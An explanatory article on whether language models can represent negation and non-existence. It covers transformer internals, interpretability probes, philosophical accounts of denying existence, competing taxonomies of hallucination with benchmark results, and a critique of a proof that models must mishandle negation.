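# Negation and non-existence in language models, and how they bear on hallucination

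## What would it take for a model to represent that something is not so?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its output can be fluent but false, or fluent but unsupported by the document it should be based on. Researchers call both hallucination. Often the false text describes something that does not exist, such as a book that nobody wrote or a ruling that no court issued. Models also make mistakes with negation, which turns a claim into the claim that it is false, usually with "not" or "no" in English. For example, a user who rejects an answer and asks for a different one may get the same answer again.

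One explanation for both failures is that the model's internal representations cannot encode that a fact does not hold. Asher and Bhar (2024) use a proof to argue for a version of this explanation in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*. Testing the explanation requires some knowledge of how a model computes its next word, and some care with the phrase "does not hold", which people use for situations that call for quite different answers.

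### Four situations that look alike

The simplest case of something not being so is a false claim, such as the claim that Canberra is the capital of New Zealand. Both places exist, and a well-informed speaker can correct the mistake by naming Wellington.

A name can also refer to nothing. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Le Verrier proposed that a planet, Vulcan, orbited between Mercury and the sun, but no such planet exists. No length of time correctly answers "How long is a year on Vulcan?", because the question presupposes that Vulcan exists. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, has a "false premise" category for such cases.

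A real thing is unfamiliar to a model when the model has learned little or nothing about it, such as a hamlet whose name never appeared in the training text. A question about the hamlet's church is reasonable, but the model lacks the answer.

The supplied document may also lack the answer. For example, a user might paste in a lease that has no clause about pets and ask whether tenants may keep a dog. *AbstentionBench* labels this case "underspecified context", since a fuller lease would settle the question. It uses a separate label, "answer unknown", for questions that have no agreed answer and that no extra detail would settle.

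A good reply denies that Canberra is the capital and that Vulcan exists. For the hamlet and the lease, it abstains, perhaps with "I don't know". Denial requires knowledge that abstention does not. The two are harder to tell apart with invented names, because a made-up name and an obscure real one can leave a model in much the same position. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts made up to ensure that they do not exist, found that models behave on them much as they do on rare real ones. Invented concepts are therefore a useful substitute for rare knowledge, but a failure on one may reflect only unfamiliarity and not show whether the model can represent non-existence. Vulcan is a better test of that, since plenty of text discusses the planet and says that it does not exist.

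### From tokens to the next word

ChatGPT, Claude and most other current assistants are transformers, a type of neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the parts of a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises every list. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state.

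Each layer works in two steps. Attention moves information between positions. For each token it compares the token's state with its own and earlier states, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adds in a mixture of information from those positions according to the weights. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then treats each position separately: it multiplies the state by a matrix of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with the retrieval of facts, among other things. Write h for the states that enter a layer and leave out some rescaling, and the layer computes

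h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention and MLP steps each add to the hidden state, so at any layer it is the sum of the original embedding and everything those steps have added so far. This lets researchers study the effect of each contribution separately.

After the last layer, the next token depends only on the state at the final position. The model multiplies that state by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, the program then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

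This design limits where a model can represent a denial. Attention reaches only backward, so in "The planet Vulcan does not exist" the state at "Vulcan" cannot reflect the later "not". If the model represents the denial at all, it does so at "not" or after it. Similarly, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions that follow. The model also has no separate output channel for denial. "No" is a token like any other, and the model must assign it a higher probability than the alternatives.

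### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off hidden states. To look for truth, the researcher might run a few thousand true and false statements through a model, save the hidden state h at the last token of each, and fit a formula w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, so that true statements score above zero and false ones below. The researcher then tests the formula on statements that weren't used to fit it. The weights also define a direction, a line through the space of hidden states along which the property increases or decreases. Many properties have such a direction, but Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and regard linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

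The logit lens, which needs no training, converts a hidden state from a middle layer into word predictions by applying the unembedding matrix to it, as if the model stopped there. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model is partway through a repeating sequence, A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, may enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer. But middle layers may not store information in a format that the unembedding matrix can decode, so a garbled readout is weak evidence about what a layer represents.

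A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the z's at zero. Researchers label each dictionary item, or latent, by looking at the texts that activate it most. The labels deserve some suspicion because retraining with a different random seed can produce a substantially different dictionary, and a latent for a general property may fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed part of its role. In one example from the survey, a "starts with S" latent fails to activate on the word "short". A latent labeled "does not exist" could have similar gaps.

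The evidence so far is observational. A causal intervention changes or removes part of the model's internal activity to see whether the output changes. One version deletes a direction w from a hidden state h by replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which removes the component along w and leaves the rest unchanged. Another, activation patching, copies part of a hidden state from the model's run on one input into its run on another. If a researcher copies what looks like a "false" signal into the processing of a true statement and the model now answers "false", that is good evidence that the signal affects the model's answer.

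### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that hidden states carry information about a property, but the rest of the model may never use that information. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and check how accurate it still is. Negative results are hardly more conclusive. A weak probe can miss information that is present, and deleting a direction from the hidden states may have no effect because the model holds the same information elsewhere.

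*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of a model that represents the right answer but doesn't use it in its output. The right answer is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the final hidden state contains it exactly. The score for answering 0 is always 0, while the score for answering 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model picks the higher score, so it always answers 0 and is wrong half the time, even though one could always work out the right answer from the score for answering 1.

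*What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model's hidden states even though the model had hallucinated. Laubrock tested six openly available base models, which are trained only to continue text, and the assistants that developers made from them by further training. In every model, probes identified whether negated statements were true with accuracy at or near ceiling. Several of the base models still answered poorly, and the further training fixed their answers.

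Philosophers have tried to say what representation requires beyond information that can be read from a model's hidden states. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets conditions close to the first two but rejects the third. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the third as redundant for its purposes. By the shared conditions of information and use, a model represents that Canberra is not New Zealand's capital if its hidden states carry the information that "Canberra is New Zealand's capital" is false and its answers depend on that information.

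### How to deny that Vulcan exists

Non-existence seems to pose a further problem, and an old one, because it can look impossible to correctly deny that something exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006) derives this problem from four assumptions.

1. Only a meaningful sentence can be true.
2. Every part of a meaningful sentence has a meaning.
3. A name with a meaning refers to something.
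4. If a name refers to something, then a sentence denying that thing's existence is false.

If "The planet Vulcan does not exist" is true, then it is meaningful, and so is the name "Vulcan". But if a meaningful name must refer to something, then Vulcan exists and the sentence is false. The same problem can be raised for models, since a hidden state about Vulcan would seem to require that Vulcan exist.

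In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) argued that a phrase such as "the present King of France" has no meaning on its own. The whole sentence has a meaning, which can be spelled out without the phrase. "The present King of France is bald" means that exactly one thing is now King of France and that thing is bald. Nothing fits the description, so the sentence is false, and we don't have to posit a nonexistent king for it to be about. If "Vulcan" is short for "the planet between Mercury and the sun", then "Vulcan does not exist" means that it is not the case that exactly one thing is a planet between Mercury and the sun.

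The truth of a negative sentence can depend on what the "not" applies to. "The King of France is not bald" is false if it means that there is a King of France and he has hair, but true if it means that there is no bald King of France. Russell called the occurrence of "the King of France" primary in the first reading and secondary in the second. Questions about non-existent things tend to invite replies that assume the things exist. Any figure for the length of the year on the non-existent planet Vulcan is false, and so is "Vulcan's year is not 20 days long" if it is taken as a remark about the planet, so a true reply has to deny that the planet exists.

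Russell's method applies directly to descriptions, but "Pegasus" is a name. Quine (1948), in *On What There Is*, extended the method to names by replacing them with descriptions, such as "the winged horse that was captured by Bellerophon". If no description comes to hand, Quine turns the name into a verb and speaks of "the thing that pegasizes". Denying that Pegasus exists then means denying that exactly one thing pegasizes. The denial does not commit the speaker to there being a Pegasus, and it is not about the idea of Pegasus in people's heads.

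One objection to the analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Kripke, is that names are not abbreviated descriptions: someone who thinks of Socrates as the philosopher who drank hemlock would still be talking about Socrates if the hemlock story were a myth. The analysis also turns the true sentence "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus" into a false one. Meinong held that names like "Zeus" refer to objects that do not exist. Positive free logic allows a sentence to be true even if it contains a name that refers to nothing. Tim Crane argues that the real difficulty lies with other truths about the non-existent, such as the one about Zeus, rather than with denials of existence.

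This dispute matters less for language models than it might, because Russell and Quine showed at least one coherent way to deny existence without representing a missing object. Their analysis concerns what sentences mean and does not predict how a network stores them, but it does mean that a model needs only a representation of the description, which it can build from familiar words, and some mark that nothing fits it. Non-existence then becomes a special case of negation, so a model with no way to encode negation could not encode non-existence this way either.

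### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that language models "cannot represent negation" may mean the weak claim that models encode negation unreliably, or the strong claim that no transformer, however well trained, can encode in its hidden states that a fact does not hold.

The weak form of the claim is about error rates, so it can be true of one model and false of its successor. It gains support if errors increase when "not" is added to sentences with many different wordings, or if a probe that separates true from false affirmative sentences fails on negated ones. Evidence against it would be an internal signal that generalizes to new topics and phrasings, together with answers that follow that signal. Laubrock's base models are harder to classify because they have a good signal but give poor answers. They use negation unreliably, but this is little evidence that they fail to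 encode it.

The strong form is a universal claim, so one solid counterexample refutes it. The counterexample must be a signal in the hidden state that tracks whether the whole statement is true. Detecting the word "not" isn't enough, since the state at that token would almost certainly reflect it. Given the sentences "Paris is in France", "Paris is not in France", "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan", a detector for "not" groups the two negated sentences together, while a detector for truth has to group "Paris is in France" with "Paris is not in Japan". No single direction can do that if the hidden state merely adds a signal for "not" to a signal for whether Paris is in the place named, so the model must already have combined the two. It would be serious evidence against the strong form if a probe passed this test on fresh sentences and beat the same probe on a randomly initialized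 network, and if altering the direction it found flipped the model's answers.

Evidence for the strong form is harder to find. The claim needs an argument about the architecture itself that rules out every possible setting of the model's weights and uses a sense of "encode" that its opponents would recognize. Wrong answers are not enough, however many there are, because a model can hold the information and still fail to use it, and failed probes are not enough either.

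## What kinds of hallucination do researchers distinguish?

Sorting a model's wrong answers by kind narrows the possible explanations for them. A model that never learned a fact fails for a different reason from a model that learned it and answers wrongly anyway, and neither failure need have anything to do with negation. Researchers have proposed many ways of sorting hallucinations. Most had other purposes, such as checking summaries or choosing a remedy, and their categories don't line up well. The differences are easiest to see on particular errors, such as these five:

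- A user asks for a moon of Jupiter other than Europa, and the model answers "Europa".
- A user asks about a composer whose name the user made up, and the model supplies a biography.
- The model gives the wrong birth year for a real but little-known botanist.
- Given the lease with no clause about pets, the model replies that tenants may keep one small dog.
- A user asks about a real hamlet, and the model replies that no such place exists.

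### Comparing a summary with its article

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination goes back to research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles, some written by four neural systems and some by BBC journalists. Three annotators marked any words the article did not support. A hallucination was intrinsic if the words misused material from the article and extrinsic if they brought in material from elsewhere.

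One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan. Calling Khan a "former London mayor" was an intrinsic hallucination, since Khan and the office both appear in the article. Renaming the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith" was an extrinsic one. The labels were meant to help with diagnosis. Intrinsic errors suggest that a system represents the article poorly, while extrinsic errors suggest that it generates text without relying much on the article.

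Neither label means that a statement is false. Journalists add background that the article leaves out, so 76.9% of their summaries contained a hallucination by this definition, about the same share as the systems' summaries. Maynez and colleagues called the true additions "factual hallucinations" and were willing to accept them where they improved a summary. The systems rarely produced true additions, and over 90% of the best system's hallucinations were wrong. Another system wrote about a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin, who does not exist.

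Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, extended the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to dialogue, question answering, translation and text written from data tables. They also changed the definitions so that an intrinsic hallucination had to contradict the source, while an extrinsic one was anything the source could neither support nor refute. Some hallucinations therefore change category. For example, "former London mayor" becomes extrinsic because the article doesn't include whether Khan had been mayor, so the phrase doesn't contradict it.

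Ji and colleagues include a mistaken negation among their examples of intrinsic hallucination. A Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday is translated into English as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." Ji and colleagues have no separate category for negation, and they group this error with one in which a system described a moderately priced hotel as expensive.

### Comparing an answer with the world

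Chatbot users often ask questions without supplying a document, so the answer has no source text to contradict. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the older pair of categories with factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or can't be checked against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from what the user supplied or asked for, or contradict themselves. They argued that the older categories were designed for summarization and didn't suit assistants, which take on open-ended tasks, are supposed to follow instructions and make mostly factual errors.

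Factuality hallucinations are either factual contradictions or factual fabrications. A factual contradiction gets a checkable fact wrong, either by naming the wrong entity (Edison as inventor of the telephone) or by stating the wrong relation (Edison as inventor of the light bulb, which he only improved). A factual fabrication is a statement that no available source can verify, such as the claim that the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. In a faithfulness hallucination, the model ignores an instruction, misreports a supplied passage or contradicts its own reasoning, as when it goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3.

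The category of fabrication covers invented things, but it is loosely defined, because "unverifiable" applies both to a claim about a tiger that never lived and to a true fact that nobody wrote down.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still uses this split. *HalluScan* (2026) classes invented entities as factual hallucinations and adds failure to follow instructions as a third main type. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) broadens the factual category to include correct statements that no training example supports, such as lucky guesses, on the grounds that the model's reasoning must have failed.

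### Comparing an answer with the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues against counting every factual error as a hallucination. It defines extrinsic hallucinations as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucinations as output inconsistent with the input. It treats factuality, or whether the output is true, separately.

In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By 2024 that is false, but it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they were held. The model answers Paris, which is factually correct but an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. The remedies also differ, because abstaining prevents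 a hallucination but doesn't add to what the model knows. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction between hallucination and factual error.

Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing some questions from Wikipedia pages, which most models have presumably seen, and others about things that no model can have seen because they do not exist.

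They made 8,000 names for non-existent things by mixing words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked them against databases of real names. They got another 1,950 names for businesses, events and products from language models. Two models proposed names, a third combined them, and a web search screened out any already in use. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as one for information about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Another language model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. The false acceptance rate is the share of all prompts for which the reply treated the thing as real.

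The table gives this rate for six of the 13 models, along with how often each model declined to answer the Wikipedia questions, all in percent.

| Model | False acceptance, mixed names | False acceptance, model-written names | Declined Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
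| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 78.0 | 7.8 |

All 13 models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the numbers, but every model did worse on the mixed names. This may be because a made-up Latin species name looks just like thousands of obscure real ones, while a real shop called Storyhouse would be more likely to appear in a model's training data.

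Llama 3.1 8B rarely accepted a fake, but it also declined 83% of the questions it should have been able to answer (last column), so much of its success may come from a general reluctance to answer. Such reluctance doesn't guarantee that a model will reject fakes, though, since Claude 3 Sonnet declined more than half of the Wikipedia questions and still accepted most of the mixed names.

The scoring is strict about hedged replies. When one Claude model described an invented plant as native to Mexico and added that this was all it could confidently provide, the reply still counted as an acceptance. *PhantomBench* similarly defines any information about a non-existent concept as a hallucination.

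### Sorting errors by what the model knows

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate errors a model makes because it lacks the relevant knowledge from errors it makes despite having that knowledge.

In one study, researchers asked a model each trivia question six times with a neutral prompt. If the correct answer never appeared, they attributed the error to ignorance. If it appeared all six times, they assumed the model knew the answer and tried to induce an error with a different prompt. They counted a wrong answer to that prompt as an error despite knowledge. The mildest of these prompts was an instruction to be factual and precise, and the harshest began with three wrong answers to other questions.

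Across three small open models, 4% to 24% of the known answers went wrong in this way. Even the mild prompt was enough for some. Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the neutral prompt, and switched to the Arctic fox when told to be factual. (The neutral prompt also contained three worked examples and the mild one only a single example, so the instruction may not be what caused the change.)

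Simhi and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were selected, since the model had already answered every "known" question correctly six times out of six. The selection also leaves out questions that a model gets right only some of the time.

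*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), adds the model's certainty to the classification. When a model has the knowledge to answer correctly, they call a high-certainty error "certainty misalignment" and a low-certainty error "hesitation". When it lacks that knowledge, they call a high-certainty error an "uninformed guess" and a low-certainty error "informed hedging".

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined how much hallucination comes from ignorance by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted the fact as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as "Which band played its first gig at this club?" and "At which club did this band play its first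 gig?"

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without a reasoning step before the answer. The gap is wider because the test for knowing is much harder to pass than the test for encoding, and facts from Wikipedia are more widely available than most. Even so, a failure to encode such facts probably doesn't explain most of these models' errors on them.

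In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) restrict "hallucination" to confident errors, which they classify by repeating the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. They call the error a semantic illusion if any version gets the right answer, and a confabulation if every version gets a confident wrong answer. If no version gets the right answer but at least one gets an expression of uncertainty, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

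The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to say "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. The question has a false presupposition, like the one about the length of Vulcan's year.

The labels stabilized after about ten rewordings, and they predicted which errors could be fixed. Seven existing methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and about 4% of the confabulations. The methods did not use the rewordings that determined the labels, so this difference isn't just a result of how the labels were defined.

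The boundary between confabulation and uncertainty is much less stable. Confabulations made up 36% of the errors at first. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Most of the apparent confabulations were therefore on questions where the model would admit uncertainty if invited to. The label also applies to the question rather than to each reply, so a confident invention can be counted as "expressed uncertainty" because the model answered "I don't know" to the same question under a different prompt.

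### The same five errors in five schemes

The table sorts the five errors by the published definitions. Some entries are judgment calls.

| Error | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Europa" again | Intrinsic, if the request counts as a source | Faithfulness (instruction) | Intrinsic | Despite knowledge, if the model can name another moon | Semantic illusion, if a rewording works |
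| Biography for a made-up name | No clear place without a source | Factuality (fabrication) | Extrinsic | No clear place | Depends on whether a denial counts as the right answer |
| Wrong birth year | Intrinsic, if world knowledge counts as the source | Factuality (contradiction) | Extrinsic, unless the training data has the same wrong year | Ignorance or despite knowledge | Semantic illusion or confabulation, unless a rewording draws out only uncertainty |
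| Dog rule missing from the lease | Extrinsic | Faithfulness (context) | Intrinsic | Not covered | Not tested |
| Denial of a real hamlet | Intrinsic, if world knowledge counts as the source | Factuality (contradiction), but no subtype fits | Extrinsic | Ignorance or despite knowledge | Semantic illusion or confabulation, unless a rewording draws out only uncertainty |

The definitions conflict most over the lease example. Ji and colleagues would call the invented rule about dogs extrinsic, because the lease neither supports nor refutes it. Bang and colleagues use documents that lack the answer to test for intrinsic hallucination, although the invented rule also fits part of their definition of "extrinsic". Two papers could therefore correctly report opposite trends in "extrinsic hallucination". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) puts cases like the lease in a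 separate question type, because they fall outside the taxonomy of causes on which its other three types are based.

Europa is a moon of Jupiter, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the reply "Europa" without comparing it with the request. A benchmark that checks only facts can therefore easily miss the failures with "not" that matter most for negation.

The made-up composer is a problem for the schemes based on knowledge. Simhi and colleagues look for a known correct answer in the model's output, but no birthplace is correct for someone who never lived. One could treat "there is no such composer" as the correct answer, but then a model that had never encountered the name would count as not knowing that the composer doesn't exist, just as a model that had never encountered a real composer's name would count as not knowing their birthplace. The scheme would again put non-existence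 and unfamiliarity in the same category.

In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, Korun (2026) proposes a type called "coverage gaps" for regions where a model's embeddings form no clusters. Made-up names could plausibly fall in these regions. But Korun examined only the embeddings that older models such as BERT and GPT-2 look up before their first layer, and presents the results as groundwork for detecting the types. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) instead compares a reply with the region occupied by replies that suit the question. If the question is about a made-up composer, it is unclear what belongs in that region apart from a denial that the composer exists.

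None of the five schemes has a category for wrongly denying that something exists. Huang and colleagues divide contradictions into wrong entities and wrong relations, and the reply about the hamlet contains neither. Bang and colleagues do separate such denials from abstention in their Wikipedia test, which counts "I don't know that place" as declining to answer and "there is no such place" as a wrong answer.

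The neglected error of denying that a real hamlet exists is useful evidence about negation, because it shows that a model can produce a denial but apply it to the wrong name. A model that denied the existence of anything with an unfamiliar name would do very well on made-up names and badly on real hamlets. A test with only made-up names therefore can't distinguish knowing that something doesn't exist from habitually denying whatever is unfamiliar.

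An inability to encode that a fact does not hold would not explain all five errors either. It could explain the repeated "Europa" and perhaps the biography, but a wrong birth year can be explained without it. Asher and Bhar use "strong hallucination" for another kind of error, output that would be wrong whatever the facts were. A reader can therefore identify it without checking a document or fact. The closest category in Huang and colleagues' scheme is self-contradiction.

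### Is "hallucination" one thing?

These disagreements support an old complaint that the word "hallucination" is too loose to name a single phenomenon. Researchers use it even more loosely outside language models. Ji and colleagues trace it to computer vision, where it first described a useful technique for filling in plausible detail when enlarging or repairing an image. Researchers later applied it to programs that report objects that aren't in a picture. This is close to the sense used for text, with the picture as the source. They also apply it to images that aren't claims and so can't be false. For example, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, may blend training examples into an impossible sample, such as a hand with six fingers.

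In language research, Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the many overlapping classification schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out the categories.

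This looseness affects how well detectors appear to work. The uncertainty-based detectors that Kim and colleagues tested gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61 out of 1, to replies in the "expressed uncertainty" group, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A detector can therefore look good by catching replies that already express uncertainty, which are the ones that least need catching.

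The word "hallucination" can be defended as a description of what a reader faces, not a claim about its cause. Ji and colleagues argue roughly this, saying that hallucinated text reads naturally, seems to rest on something real and is hard to spot, much as a hallucination feels like perception. That seems a fair reason to keep the word for warning users, but it gives little reason to expect a single explanation or cure.

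*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives even more weight to readers and criticizes the standard schemes for classifying only the text. These schemes give the same label to a hedged error that a user ignores and a confident error that a user acts on. The difference matters for assessing harm, but a user's reaction reveals little about what went wrong inside the model.

A category based on causes can also become too broad. *HalluClear* (2026), which classifies the errors of agents that operate computer screens, warns that almost any mistake can be described as ignorance of some fact. It therefore limits its factual category to errors about general knowledge from outside the software.

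Some researchers prefer the term "confabulation". In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something absent, and Huang and colleagues concede that this only loosely resembles text generation. Confabulation is a clinical term for a false account that fills a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. It fits the example of the made-up composer well, since the model has nothing to recall but still generates an account. In an earlier study cited by Kim and colleagues, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

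Kim and colleagues reply that the clinical term "confabulation" implies missing or inaccessible memory, so it fits only the errors that persist through every rewording of the prompt. They treat confabulation as one kind of hallucination. Research on the knowledge stored in models supports their view. Llama 3.1 8B had no gap in its memory about Greenland's national animal, and when GPT-5 was given the source passages for facts it had failed to recall, it could supply most of them.

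## Is there a proof that language models must mishandle negation?

The strong claim that no transformer can encode negation needs a general argument. Asher and Bhar offer a proof that language models must make logical errors, with negation as the main example. The arithmetic in the proof is correct, but it is unclear what its probabilities mean and whether a user would ever notice the "errors" it derives.

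### Affirmation and strong hallucination

A language model assigns a string s, given a context C, the probability μ(s | C), which is the product of the probabilities of the string's tokens, each given C and the tokens before it. Asher and Bhar say that a model affirms s, given C, if its decoding method picks s. The method may pick the most likely string or sample one according to the probabilities.

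They then compare μ with "objective" distributions, which assign probabilities to statements, obey the laws of probability and cover every way the world could be. A model strongly hallucinates that p if the probability it assigns to p differs significantly from p's probability under every objective distribution. For an ordinary hallucination, the model's probability only has to differ from p's probability under the distribution for the actual world.

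The example comes from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. The premise was "A young girl rides her bike" and the hypothesis was "This little girl is riding her bike". The instructions were to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis could not be false given the premise. The model wrote that the hypothesis could not be false but then answered "neutral", so its response was wrong whatever the facts about the girl.

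### The proof

Proposition 1 gives two conditions, and either one is supposed to guarantee strong hallucination.

Under condition (i), some probability goes to strings other than a sentence and its negation. Any model that generates free text meets this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's next string is "The bridge is open" with probability 0.020, "The bridge is not open" with probability 0.005, and something else with probability 0.975. The first two probabilities sum to 0.025. But the bridge is either open or not, so the probabilities of the two statements sum to 1 under every objective distribution, and the model's distribution matches none of these.

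Under condition (ii), the distribution covers logical truths or valid steps of reasoning. A sentence of the form "Not (Q and not Q)" is true whatever Q is, so it should have probability 1, but a distribution over strings can give probability 1 to only one of the many such sentences. Likewise, a step that follows from earlier steps should have probability 1 given those steps, but a model that assigned it 1 could never continue in any other way.

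Asher and Bhar attribute strong hallucinations to how models compute internal representations of logical operators, and point out that attention handles "not" like any other token. But their proof depends only on the output distribution, so it applies to any device that produces strings with certain probabilities.

### What the 0.020 measures

The 0.020 is the probability that the model produces "The bridge is open" next. "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not closed" can both be true, but only one of them can come next, so they have to share the probability. A bridge keeper who is certain that the bridge is open might still have only a 2% chance of saying so next.

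Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make the general point that output probabilities attach to tokens, while degrees of belief attach to propositions, the claims that sentences express, so some rule has to connect the two. One candidate is to ask the model a yes/no question, add up the probabilities of "yes" and its synonyms, and divide by the total for "yes", "no" and their synonyms. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend a rule of this kind. If we divide the bridge numbers by their sum in the same way, we get 0.020/0.025 = 0.8 for "open" and 0.2 for "not open", which are coherent.

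Keeling and Street reject even this rule, because "probably" and "unsure" are also reasonable answers and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". But the proof requires treating the raw probability of a sentence as a degree of belief, which neither paper does. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines confidence over classes of equivalent answers, so the total is one by construction.

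Asher and Bhar could reply that normalizing hides the problem. Any two positive numbers sum to one after division by their total, so the 0.8 and 0.2 are no evidence of whether the model understands "not". A fairer test is to ask about a statement and its negation in separate questions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) did this with 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the two normalized "yes" probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. The model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs, and one answer in each of those pairs must be false.

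This incoherence is real and remains after normalization, but it varies too much to be inevitable. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities as numbers, the average error fell to 0.122. For Jev, a model trained to return probabilities, it was 0.064, and Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly coherent on this test. The word "not" doesn't fully explain the incoherence either, because Qwen also gave too little probability to the negated claim when the question replaced "not" with a list of the other two labels.

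Training can reduce the problem without any change to the architecture. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models against an adversary that looked for bets that would profit from their inconsistent answers. This cut the guaranteed profit from bets on negation by two orders of magnitude. Half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers, but adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented this. Although the models became more consistent about negation, they did not hallucinate facts any less.

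### Does incoherence produce false sentences?

Suppose the model picks the more likely of the two sentences about the bridge. It picks "The bridge is open" whether the numbers are 0.020 and 0.005 or 0.8 and 0.2, because dividing both by the same total preserves their order. If the bridge is open, the output is true. Random sampling would sometimes produce the other sentence, but that would also happen with the coherent numbers, 0.8 and 0.2.

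In a more extreme case, a machine stores every fact and prints one of a thousand true sentences at random, each with probability 0.001. "The bridge is open" is one of them, and its negation has probability zero. The two probabilities sum to 0.001, so by Proposition 1 the machine must strongly hallucinate, even though it never prints a falsehood.

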